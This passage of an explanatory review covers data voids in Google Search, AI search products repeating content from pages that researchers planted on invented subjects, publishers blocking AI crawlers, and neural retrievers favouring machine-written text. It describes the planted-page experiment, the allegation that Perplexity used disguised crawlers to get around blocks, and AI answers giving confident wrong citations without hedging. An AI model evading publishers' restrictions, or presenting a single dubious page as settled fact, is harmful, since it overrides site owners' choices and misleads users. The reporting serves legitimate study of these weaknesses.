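The types overlap. The man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015 wrote that he had searched for "black on white crime" and first came to the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd first classed this phrase as a problematic query, but Guerra and colleagues treat it as a strategic new term. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase, which gave search engines better pages to show. White nationalists then switched to a phrase that nobody else was using.

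Breaking-news voids last the shortest time. Almost nobody searched for Sutherland Springs until November 2017, when a gunman attacked a Baptist church there. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were falsely linking the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, and they influenced the first page of search results. *Newsweek* ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline off before the attribution, so a genuine news article seemed to confirm the rumour.

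AI products also face questions about which little reliable material exists. After the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, Meta programmed its chatbot to give a generic reply to questions about the shooting rather than risk a wrong answer, Širovnik reported for the fact-checking site Logically Facts.

Outdated search terms most closely resemble the withdrawal of trusted sources, because reliable authors move on to a new word while people who learned the old one keep searching for it. Guerra and colleagues used "dropsy", an old name for the swelling that doctors now call edema, in their experiment. It is a clearer example than "social justice", which plenty of people still write about.

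Even this case only partly resembles a band leaving Spotify, which takes its albums with it. When doctors stop writing "dropsy", their old pages can stay online, and the void opens because search engines tend to favour newer pages. Spotify can't find the missing albums under another name, but a search engine could close the gap by recognising "dropsy" as a synonym for "edema". Plenty of reliable material about edema already exists, so nobody would have to write anything new.

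### How often Google warned its users

Google has used three separate notices to warn users when few results match their query, when results are changing quickly, and when results may not be reliable. According to the company, the third appeared when its "systems don't have high confidence in the overall quality of the results".

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, tested how often Google showed these notices. To find queries that might lead to data voids without choosing the topics themselves, they collected social media posts that linked to a page of search results, such as a post urging readers to look up a claim about vaccines. People who want to steer others into a data void use links like these. The posts, from 2006 to 2023, contained 1.4 million different queries on subjects including music, sport and politics. The researchers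 ran every query through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

About 1% of the queries produced a notice, nearly always about relevance. Warnings about low quality were extremely rare and didn't appear at all in the last round.

Robertson and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many pages of search results deserved a warning. The simpler one averaged existing reliability scores, which run from 0 to 1, for the websites on each page and counted the page as a data void if the average was 0.5 or less. For the other, they trained a neural network on pages that Google had flagged to find similar ones, and counted only those it classified with at least 90% confidence.

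| Round | Google's low-quality warnings | Data voids by reliability scores | Data voids by neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0.021% | 0.83% | 1.16% |
| March 2024 | 0.015% | 0.72% | 0.44% |
| September 2024 | None | 0.63% | 0.72% |

The neural network found about 58 times as many data voids as Google had flagged in October 2023, and about 29 times as many in March 2024.

These multiples are less reliable than they look. A quarter of the pages in the network's training sample had carried a warning, compared with about one in 5,000 in the full collection. When real cases are this rare, even a small error rate can produce a large share of the flags. Wrongly flagging just 1% of the 1.4 million pages would produce about 14,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the roughly 16,000 pages the network flagged in October 2023. Two people checked only its top 20 predictions by hand.

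The reliability scores give totals of a similar size, which is somewhat reassuring, but they don't match Google's judgement well. Only 18% of the pages that Google flagged in October 2023 fell below the cutoff. Google was evidently measuring something other than the websites' average reputation, or measuring it badly. It seems safe to conclude that Google warned about a small fraction of the poor result pages in this collection, but not that the fraction was one in 50.

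The warnings were also unstable. Of the 301 queries that produced a warning in October 2023, 154 no longer did by March 2024, while 74 other queries had gained one. In June 2024 the researchers reran each of the original 301 queries 73 times over 17 days. A warning appeared every time for 40 queries, sometimes for 90 and never for 166. The other five returned no results. One query about vaccines got a warning in 56 of its 73 runs.

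The researchers found no simple rule for when the warning appeared across all 90 unstable queries, but for 25 of them it appeared exactly when one particular page was among the results. Most likely, the warning depends on whether a score passes a threshold, and these queries score so close to it that small changes in the results make the warning appear or disappear. If so, Google set the threshold very high, accepting that it would miss many data voids in order to avoid unnecessary warnings.

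No query that used one of Google's advanced operators got a low-quality warning, even when it restricted the search to a single website with a reliability score of zero. Robertson and colleagues point out that the warning was deliberately vague about which results were poor, and that on a page with results from only one website it would have been an open accusation against that site. Google has also written that users may choose to look for content it considers low-quality, and that it respects their choice. This is reasonable when people write their own queries, but less so when they follow a search link that somebody else set up, because Google doesn't tell them that the link restricts the results.

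Robertson and colleagues estimate that Google users might encounter 38.5 million data voids a day, although they acknowledge that their queries don't represent ordinary searches. Judging by Google's own figures, this estimate seems much too high. Notices about poor relevance appeared on about 1% of the queries in their audit, but Google reports them on 0.010% of searches in the European Union in late 2024 and 0.111% in early 2025. If the audit overstated data voids by the same factor, the true number would be between 400,000 and 4.4 million a day.

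### Whether the warnings still exist

Google's warnings about low-quality content disappeared in August 2024. *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams, 2025) reports that Google made no announcement and that Williams's team noticed the change during tests on several computers in different US states.

Better search results do not explain why the warning disappeared. Google updated its ranking software that August, but the average reliability score across all queries rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole study. For the queries that had received a warning in both earlier rounds, the score fell from 0.627 in March to 0.619 in September, so their results were about as poor as before but no longer had a warning above them. Robertson and colleagues also found no sign that another type of notice had replaced it.

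In its report under the EU's code on disinformation for the second half of 2024, Google (2025) states that warnings about potentially unreliable results appeared on 0.0000053% of EU searches, or about one in 19 million. Some Europeans therefore saw the warning during those six months, but it could have ended in August or continued at a very low rate.

Google left this figure out for the first half of 2025 without giving a reason. The other two notices became more than ten times as common between the two reports. Google probably changed how it triggers or counts them, since both jumped at once and a sudden shortage of good web pages is hard to believe.

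Google's report for the second half of 2025 (Google, 2026) still describes notices designed for data voids. It adds that Google is exploring new ways to present helpful information "through our AI features", but again gives no number for unreliable results. Google's undated help page *Reliable results on Search* still tells users they might see the message "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search."

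Google's documents therefore imply that the warning exists, but it stopped appearing in the only large independent audit. Repeating the searches would show whether it has come back, and Google could settle the question by publishing the missing figure.

### An experiment with planted pages

Natural data voids are hard to study in AI search because researchers can't be sure what the model would have found otherwise. Guerra and colleagues therefore created their own by inventing 56 subjects, which covered the five types of data void and the fields of business, health, law, politics and technology. The subjects included a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red and the meaningless phrase "algorithmic sanctuary zones". They first asked ChatGPT about each subject to confirm that the web held little or nothing on it.

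The researchers then had ChatGPT write one web page of 700 to 1,000 words for each subject, checked the pages by hand and put them online. Each page contained made-up names or facts that they could look for in answers. They chose harmless subjects and took the pages down after the experiment.

The team questioned ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. For each subject they wrote a neutral question, an enthusiastic one and a sceptical one, and they collected 504 responses in total. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so the exact rates may be out of date.

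The planted page appeared in 31% of the responses. In 144 of them, the AI used the page's content and linked to it. In five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the page as a source. The 15 pages on the websites least visible to search engines never appeared. Excluding those pages, the rate was 42.3%.

A new page about an invented subject has no history of clicks, likes or shares, so engagement can't explain why the AI products used these pages. They searched, found one page that matched and based an answer on it. Substitution can therefore happen without maximising engagement, because a system that only looks for the most relevant page may have almost no pages to choose from. Like systems that maximise engagement, it will usually show a poor match rather than nothing.

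The planted pages varied greatly in how often they appeared. One about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine responses to questions about it, while several others on visible websites appeared in none. After accounting for the type of void, subject area, website, product and tone of the question, the researchers attribute 37% of the remaining variation to unidentified differences between individual subjects. Outdated terms, the type of void closest to the withdrawal of trusted sources, did not differ reliably from the average. Questions that assumed a conspiracy brought up the planted page least often, perhaps because they triggered the models' safeguards.

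Guerra and colleagues report that choosing another product or asking more sceptically gave users little protection. The finding about tone seems sound. Sceptical questions brought up the planted page 28% of the time and enthusiastic ones 34%. That gap could be chance, and the analysis rules out an effect large enough to double or halve the odds of the page appearing.

The finding about products needs more care, because similar averages hide large differences:

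| Visibility of the website | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| Medium | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| Low | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini used pages on the most visible website about twice as often as ChatGPT did, and pages on moderately visible ones a third as often. The products' overall rates were about equal only because of the mix of websites in the experiment. Someone worried about a particular kind of website could well be safer with one product than another.

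The experiment did not compare data voids with subjects that reliable authors have covered well, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that one page can be enough in a data void, but not how much the void contributed. One planted page, which made a nonsensical claim connected with the heavily reported Epstein case, appeared in only one of nine responses. Competition from so much genuine coverage might explain that result, but some pages without such competition did worse, so this one case is weak evidence. On ordinary news subjects, where many reliable outlets remain even if some block AI search, one planted page would presumably be much less likely to appear in answers.

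The experiment also begins when somebody asks about the invented subject. Hardly anyone would ask about red aircraft in Singapore unless they had heard the claim somewhere, so a real manipulator would have to create that demand as well as the page. The experiment doesn't measure how difficult that is. When a trusted source actually withdraws, a manipulator can skip this step because the demand already exists.

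### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known real-world case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. AI products sometimes cite these sites, and researchers disagree about why.

One explanation is "LLM grooming", in which the network deliberately floods the web with articles so that AI models absorb them in training or find them when searching. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) studied references to Kremlin-linked websites in the answers of several popular chatbots and, according to Guerra and colleagues, attributed these references to data voids rather than flooding. On this account, the chatbots cited the sites because little else was available on the question.

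The two explanations lead to different predictions. If volume alone were enough, the network's stories should also turn up in answers about the most reported events of the war in Ukraine, and in answers that a model gives without searching the web. If data voids are the cause, the stories should appear mainly when someone asks about an obscure claim that reliable outlets have ignored, and should become rarer once a reliable outlet covers it.

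The planted pages partly support the data-void explanation. A single page was often enough, so an AI product can cite a dubious website even when nobody has flooded the web with pages. But Guerra and colleagues never published more than one page per subject, so their results don't show whether many pages would have had a greater effect. They also tested only what models retrieve through search. A model could have been trained on the network's articles, which would need a separate test.

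The explanations are also more compatible than they seem. A network that publishes a huge number of pages will have one about almost any obscure claim, including many that no newspaper has examined. Flooding could then work by filling data voids. The operators might well intend to influence AI models, and the data voids would explain where they succeed.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If volume is the problem, AI companies should identify the network and exclude it from search and training data. If data voids are the problem, excluding one network helps only until another site fills the same gap, and reliable authors would help more by writing about the claims. But newspapers would then have to spend time on obscure falsehoods, and might make them better known. The debunking articles about Sutherland Springs had this drawback, as Golebiewski and boyd warn that even headlines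 meant to refute a rumour can help it spread.

### How AI answers hide thin sourcing

Guerra and colleagues illustrate the danger with a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. The supplement doesn't exist, and the only pages about it come from someone who hopes to sell it. An ordinary results page would show the parent a few unfamiliar websites, perhaps a blog or a fringe forum, and no hospital, regulator or newspaper. That mix is a warning sign, even if the search engine doesn't add a warning. An AI answer turns the same pages into a few fluent paragraphs, which look much the same whether the model drew on one source or fifty.

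The links don't fully make up for this. A link to the seller's page looks like a link to a medical journal until the reader opens it. Guerra and colleagues also cite research showing that citations can increase people's trust in AI-written text. The five responses that used a planted page without linking to it gave readers no direct way to check the source.

The model could instead mention in the answer that it had found only one source. In the experiment it usually didn't. Of the 149 responses that used a planted page's content, 40 (26.8%) contained any hedge or warning, such as a remark that nobody had confirmed the claim. Tone mattered more here than it did for whether the page appeared:

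| Tone of the question | Responses using the planted page | Responses with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Enthusiastic | 55 | 14 (25%) |
| Sceptical | 44 | 18 (41%) |

Warnings were thus most common for people who already had doubts and least common for those who simply asked. Even for sceptical questions, more than half of the responses that used a planted page contained no hint that anything was wrong.

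It is still uncertain how much worse this makes AI search than ordinary search. Guerra and colleagues analysed the answers but didn't test whether readers believed them, or compare those readers with people who saw a list of results. A list helps protect readers only if they notice what is missing from it. The Charleston murderer saw an ordinary results page and it did not make him wary. Robertson and colleagues also cite evidence that using a search engine can increase belief in misinformation.

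A warning about thin sourcing also has to allow for honest pages that are the only ones on their subject. A local historian may have written the only account of Harrold-Oklaunion, and a patient group may be the first to describe a rare side effect. A model can't easily distinguish these from a page about Ulvexa, but it can show the reader how few sources it found without assessing whether they are true.

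If Google moves its data-void notices into its AI features, the model's answer will have to include the warning that used to appear in a separate message. In the experiment, Gemini used a planted page in 18 of its answers to neutral questions and included a warning in one of those 18.

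## AI search after news publishers block its crawlers

When a news publisher blocks AI companies' crawlers, AI search can't fetch its reliable articles. This differs from the case of an invented supplement like Ulvexa, where no reliable articles exist. Researchers can study these blocks unusually well because each publisher's instruction to crawlers is public and web archives show when it first appeared.

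### What a publisher can block

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Since 1994, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site not to fetch. Compliance is voluntary, so to block a crawler that ignores the file, a publisher has to make its server refuse the crawler's requests.

AI companies run separate crawlers for separate jobs. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, sort the main ones by function:

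| Company | Collects training data | Indexes pages for search | Fetches a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot keeps its articles out of OpenAI's future training data, but ChatGPT can still look up today's story. To remove itself from the sources AI search can choose from, the newspaper has to block OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. ChatGPT may still draw on the paper's old articles from training, but it shouldn't be able to fetch new ones.

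A setting called Google-Extended lets publishers keep their sites out of Google's Gemini chatbot, but not out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages. AI Overviews rely on Google's ordinary search crawler, so publishers who wanted to leave them had to leave Google Search as well. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026) reported in July that Google was testing a separate control.

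Some publishers now block every crawler they haven't approved. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the *Journal*'s owner, Dow Jones, switched to this policy in May 2026. The *Journal*'s list of approved bots has more than 60 entries, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language news sites block crawlers by default.

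### Which publishers withdraw

Reliable publishers block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores publishers for bias and accuracy. As of May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, the shares were 23% and 4.6%.

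*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Kai Zhu, 2026) finds a similar gap among 9,611 news and media publishers. 47% of outlets with high factual ratings restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those with low ratings.

Two other counts give different figures. Zhou and his co-authors found that about 40% of 8,082 rated news sites had blocked AI search at some point. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports an analysis of almost 100 of the largest British and American news sites.

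| Source | Sites counted | What counts as blocking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable sites with a robots.txt file | A full ban on any of 63 AI crawlers | 60% |
| Zhu | Outlets with high factual ratings | A restriction on any AI crawler | 47% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Rated sites of every quality | A ban on search or retrieval, at any time up to December 2025 | 40% |
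| Tobitt | The largest British and American sites | A ban on any of several training crawlers | 79% |
| Tobitt | The same sites | A ban on any of four search or retrieval crawlers | 71% |

The biggest publishers block AI crawlers the most, so a sample of famous newspapers gives a high figure. Zhu's larger sample probably includes more small outlets that have never edited their robots.txt file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also left out sites without a valid robots.txt file, but counting every working site would lower their figures only slightly, to about 58% and 7%. In both comparisons, reliable outlets are roughly six times as likely to block as unreliable ones, so the gap seems more dependable than any single blocking rate.

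The gap looks much smaller when researchers test how servers respond to crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage with a program that identified itself as ClaudeBot. About 25% of reputable sites and 26% of misinformation sites refused. When the program used another Anthropic crawler name, 18% of reputable sites and 10% of misinformation sites refused. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest, perhaps because hosting companies or security software block some bots without the owner's involvement.

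### Where Perplexity's visitors went

To study how traffic changed after these withdrawals, Zhou and colleagues followed the 8,082 sites from January 2022 to December 2025. They combined reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, archived robots.txt files, and referral estimates from the analytics company Semrush. A referral here is a visit that arrives through a link in an AI answer. For the causal analysis they used Perplexity, because it had the longest record of AI referrals and publishers blocked it at many different times.

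The researchers first asked whether blocking worked. Perplexity's audience was changing, so a newspaper's referrals could have changed even without a block. To account for this, they used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares a newspaper that blocked Perplexity with others that hadn't yet. Suppose newspaper A blocks Perplexity and its referrals fall from 1,000 to 700 a month, while referrals to similar newspapers rise from 1,000 to 1,300. Without the block, A would presumably have reached 1,300 too, so the block left its referrals 46% lower than they would otherwise have been. "Staggered" means that publishers blocked at different times, so one that blocked in 2025 can serve as a comparison for one that blocked in 2024.

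The real estimates were a 46% to 48% loss of referrals, depending on the version of the method. Before the blocks, referrals to sites that later blocked the crawlers had moved in line with referrals to other sites, which supports the comparison. The percentage is an average across publishers, not the drop in total visits. The method also gives very small sites a lot of weight. A site that goes from one visit to none counts about as much as one that goes from 10,000 to 5,000.

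Zhou and colleagues also examined where the lost visits went. They grouped publishers by size, reliability and political slant, then checked whether a publisher's referrals rose as others in its group blocked Perplexity. They measured the share of the rest of the group that had blocked it, weighting each site by its 2022 search traffic. When sites with another 10% of the group's traffic blocked Perplexity, a publisher's referrals rose by about 52% for groups based on size, 17% for reliability, and 4% for political slant.

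These averages hide large differences within the groups. Converted into percentages, the estimates for the same increase in blocking are:

| Publisher's group | Change in its referrals |
|---|---|
| Largest fifth of sites | +101% |
| Second-largest fifth | +38% |
| Middle fifth | +13% |
| Second-smallest fifth | +1% |
| Smallest fifth | −14% |
| High or very high reliability | +8% |
| Mostly factual | +16% |
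| Mixed reliability | +9% |
| Low or very low reliability | −5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the displaced traffic went mainly to the largest and most reliable outlets that were still accessible. The pattern is clear for size but less consistent for reliability, since "mostly factual" sites gained more than the top reliability group for the same amount of blocking. But outlets in the top group did the great majority of the blocking, so those that stayed accessible had far more departures to benefit from.

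### How much of this is substitution

The estimated gains seem too large to be substitution alone. Suppose a group of publishers gets 1,000 visits a month from Perplexity, and the publishers that receive 100 of those visits block it. They lose about 47 visits. If all 47 go to the rest of the group in proportion to existing traffic, each remaining publisher gains about 5%, compared with the estimated 52%. An uneven split could give the typical publisher a bigger percentage gain. But if Perplexity's traffic to large publishers was growing faster for some other reason during the same months, the substitution estimate would include that growth too.

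To check for false patterns, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the size, reliability and slant labels among the publishers 100 times and repeated the analysis. The shuffled results centred on zero, and the real estimates for size and reliability were far outside their usual range, so those estimates are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But shuffling also scatters the large publishers across all the groups, which would hide any growth they had in common. The test therefore can't rule out such growth as the explanation.

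The analysis also compares groups within the same month. If unreliable sites gained visits but reliable ones gained more, the comparison would show only the difference between those gains.

A simpler comparison avoids these problems. Zhou and colleagues tracked the average reliability of the pool of sites that hadn't blocked Perplexity, weighting each site by its 2022 search traffic so that the average could change only when sites left the pool. That average fell. The average for the sites that Perplexity's users actually visited fell only modestly, and it remained higher than the average for sites that people reached through ordinary search.

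Of the cases so far, this one is the strongest evidence against the idea that any available material can take the place of departed sources. Thousands of publishers withdrew, their departure left a worse pool of sites, and the data cover which sites people visited as well as which were available. If the worst material had filled the gaps, the quality of the sites people visited should have fallen at least as fast as the quality of the pool.

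The substitution condition probably explains this, because a fake report on most news stories would have to outscore several reliable ones, which the planted pages did not have to do. AI search chooses pages largely for how well they answer a question, so Perplexity's record is weaker evidence about feeds that rank by engagement.

The downside was that visits became more concentrated. The study measures this with an index that squares each site's share of visits and adds up the results. For Perplexity, the index rose from about 260 to 590 by the end of 2025, equivalent to going from 38 equally popular sites to 17. The pool of sites had become only slightly more concentrated, so most of the increase came from choices made by Perplexity or its users.

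The study could also have missed the influence of fake sites. Referral figures count only readers who click through from an answer, so an unreliable page could shape many answers without appearing in the results. Semrush's traffic figures are estimates, and Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings apply to whole sites, not individual articles. Most importantly, the study doesn't measure machine-generated sites separately and includes only sites that have a rating. A new content farm would probably have none, so the study would leave out visits to it.

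### What the answers cite

Citations are better evidence of what AI answers contain than clicks are. In October and November 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the BBC, which blocks AI crawlers, didn't appear in ChatGPT's answers at all. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, and its next most common sources were Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*, all of which are real news outlets. The broadcaster GB News appeared in only 3% of answers, though this was still more than the BBC, as IPPR's headline points out.

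The *Guardian*'s licensing deal with OpenAI may have helped it appear in ChatGPT's answers, but the deal can't explain why it was also the most common source in Gemini's. The test shows which sources ChatGPT used after the BBC's block, but it has no earlier results for comparison, so it can't show which sources gained from the BBC's absence.

The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawlers too, but Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, notes that it was still Perplexity's most-cited news source, with 31% of links to publishers. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they do too. Content that gets through despite blocks may help explain why blocking cut Perplexity referrals by about half instead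 of ending them.

Companies that sell marketing services have published larger counts, which seem to conflict. Goodie found no citations of the *New York Times* site from ChatGPT or Gemini, but 37,642 from Grok and 4,303 from Perplexity. It concludes that blocking works on the models that comply. But PPC Land reports that in data from BuzzStream, a PR software company, about 70% of ChatGPT citations came from sites that block ChatGPT's retrieval crawlers. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* reports that one of these sites, CNBC, appeared 1,298 times despite blocking all three of OpenAI's crawlers.

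Most large news sites block at least one such crawler, so the 70% figure is less surprising than it sounds. It doesn't show whether those sites would have been cited more without the block. A citation also doesn't prove that ChatGPT fetched the page, because the article could have come from another company's search index or a licensed feed. Both counts could be right if blocking removes some publishers completely and barely affects others.

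According to Australia's ADM+S Centre, Google's AI Overviews are less likely to link to sites that block AI crawlers, even when the system can still use their content in its answers. Readers can then get a publisher's information without learning where it came from.

### When someone wants one particular article

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could find the specific article a quotation came from. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. Pasting any of these excerpts into Google returned the original article among the first three results.

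CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

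*USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of the newspaper's articles on Yahoo News. Like the screenshots in Canada, such a copy doesn't bring visitors to the newspaper's site. In other answers, AI search tools named the wrong article or invented a link. In the 200 tests of Grok 3, 154 links led to error pages. People who click an invented link discover the problem, but it can still make an answer look well sourced to those who don't click.

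In some cases, AI search could still identify articles from publishers that blocked its crawlers. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, even though the publisher blocked Perplexity's crawlers. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to access. The researchers suspected that Perplexity had ignored robots.txt but acknowledged that it could have found the information in other publications.

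Blocking doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the errors. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, yet Copilot declined to answer most often. Ten allowed Gemini's crawler, and Gemini gave only one completely correct answer in the test. The researchers ran each query once and say a repeat would probably give different answers.

The tools have changed a great deal since then, and later tests used different tasks. Press Gazette describes one in which researchers found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers about news and 30% of Perplexity's. In one answer, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about a nonexistent EU policy. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news events and found that the answers linked to news sites but rarely named the newsroom in the text. Neither test repeated the earlier search for a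 particular article, so they can't show whether AI tools have become better at finding originals.

### What blocking costs publishers

Blocking may also reduce a publisher's human audience. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) compared 30 large news sites, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers, mostly in the second half of 2023. Using the same kind of staggered comparison as the Perplexity study, they found that blocking reduced total weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks.

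Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates of the decline. One was a panel of American households, which suggests that the decline wasn't just due to fewer bot visits. But only one estimate was statistically significant. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

The researchers looked for other causes of the decline. Falling traffic didn't predict which publishers would block, and 19 of the 24 blockers had made no other changes to their robots.txt files around that time. When they assigned random blocking dates, the decline disappeared.

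It is still hard to see how blocking could have had such a large effect so quickly. Zhao and Berman think AI answers mentioned the publishers less often, so fewer people went to their sites directly. But a block on GPTBot in 2023 couldn't erase what existing models had learned. Lost referrals can't explain the decline either. The *New York Times* got 146,000 visits from Perplexity in January 2025, according to the Tow Center's article. That equals roughly 0.03% of the paper's monthly traffic in 2023, which was about 560 million visits in Zhao and Berman's data. With only 24 blockers, a few unusual newspapers could also strongly influence the result.

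Publishers may accept a small loss because they face bigger ones. Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Many publishers also block crawlers to bargain with AI companies. Nolly Evans, the chief development officer of Dow Jones, told Deck that the new policy signals to other companies that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us". If the bargaining works, the publisher grants a licence and lifts the block, as the *Wall Street Journal* did for OpenAI's crawlers.

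### Pricing search and training separately

Zhu proposes that publishers and AI companies negotiate separately over search and training. Many publishers already treat the two uses differently. Outlets with high factual ratings were 18 percentage points more likely to restrict an AI company's training crawler than the same company's search crawler, while the difference for low-rated outlets was 4 points. This makes sense because search, unlike training, can send readers back to the publisher.

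Suppose a newspaper expects to gain $10,000 a year from visits if it allows AI search, and to lose $100,000 in licensing income if it gives away its archive for training. If an AI company demands free access for both uses, the newspaper refuses, and its articles disappear from AI answers. But if the newspaper can decide on each use separately, it allows search and asks for payment for training, so AI search can show the original articles instead of substitutes.

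Convenience seems to affect these choices too. Publishers began restricting training crawlers more than search crawlers after OpenAI named GPTBot in August 2023, which gave them an obvious target. The difference narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a tool that blocks AI crawlers with one click. Some publishers may therefore have left AI search only because blocking everything was easier. A tool with separate switches for training and search might bring them back without payment.

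For other publishers, the visits are probably worth too little to justify free search access. If Perplexity provides 0.03% of a newspaper's traffic, AI companies would have to pay for search as well. IPPR worries that licensed publishers could crowd out small and local ones, which are less likely to get deals. A licence also doesn't guarantee that readers will find the original. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler and had a licensing deal through its owner, Hearst, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT identified only one of its ten articles and didn't link to it.

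## Whether ranking models favour machine-written text

Substitution would be more likely if ranking models scored machine-made items higher than human-made ones with the same content. In the example of the missing band, a real band with a predicted engagement of 0.35 would take the slot ahead of the fake, at 0.30. If the ranking model added 0.06 to anything machine-made, the fake would score 0.36 and take the slot instead. Researchers have looked for such a bonus mainly in the models that match text to search queries.

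### How a neural retriever scores a page

Older search software matches words. The standard formula, BM25, gives a page a higher score if it contains the query's words, especially rare ones. A neural retriever compares meanings instead. A language model called an encoder turns the query into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, and turns each page into a list of the same length. The score is the dot product of the two lists:

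s(q, d) = Σ qᵢdᵢ

If each list has only two numbers, a page of (0.7, 0.5) scores (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.86 for a query of (0.8, 0.6). A page of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.78, so it ranks lower.

Developers train the retriever on queries with relevant and irrelevant pages, adjusting the encoder until the relevant pages score higher. They don't choose what the encoder's numbers stand for, so anything that relevant pages have in common, including smooth prose, can raise the score.

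### Originals against machine rewrites

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had neural retrievers rank human texts alongside machine rewrites of the same texts. They used SciFact, which has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test queries, and NQ320K, which has 109,739 Wikipedia texts and 7,830 queries. The language model Llama 2 rewrote every text without seeing the queries. In a blind check of 50 pairs from each collection, human judges found the two versions equally relevant at least 98% of the time.

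Each retriever then searched the originals and rewrites together. Dai and colleagues measure the gap as the difference between the two versions' results divided by their average, so a negative gap favours the rewrites. These are the results for the top position on SciFact:

| Ranking method | Relevant original on top | Relevant rewrite on top | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% |
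| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% | −25.5% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% | −45.3% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% | −47.0% |
| monoT5 (neural, reorders BM25's results) | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% |

The last column makes the effect look larger than it is. ANCE's gap of −47% means that the rewrite ranked first in 62% of the cases where either version did. TAS-B's gap of −7% on NQ320K is close to an even split.

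BM25, a word-matching formula, favoured the human-written originals, probably because people wrote the queries and used words typical of human text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* by having GPT-4 reword the queries. Four word-matching formulas then tended to favour machine-written pages. AI search systems generate some of their own queries, so word matching may not favour human text there.

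### Whether predictable text scores higher

Language models tend to choose likely words, which makes their text more predictable than human text. Perplexity measures this:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here n is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to word i in its context. The perplexity is 4 if every word has a probability of 1/4, and 2 if every word has a probability of 1/2.

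Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that neural retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and the retriever ANCE gave it higher scores. The correlations between perplexity and score were stronger than −0.8 in all three collections, but were calculated from averages at each temperature, which hide the variation between documents.

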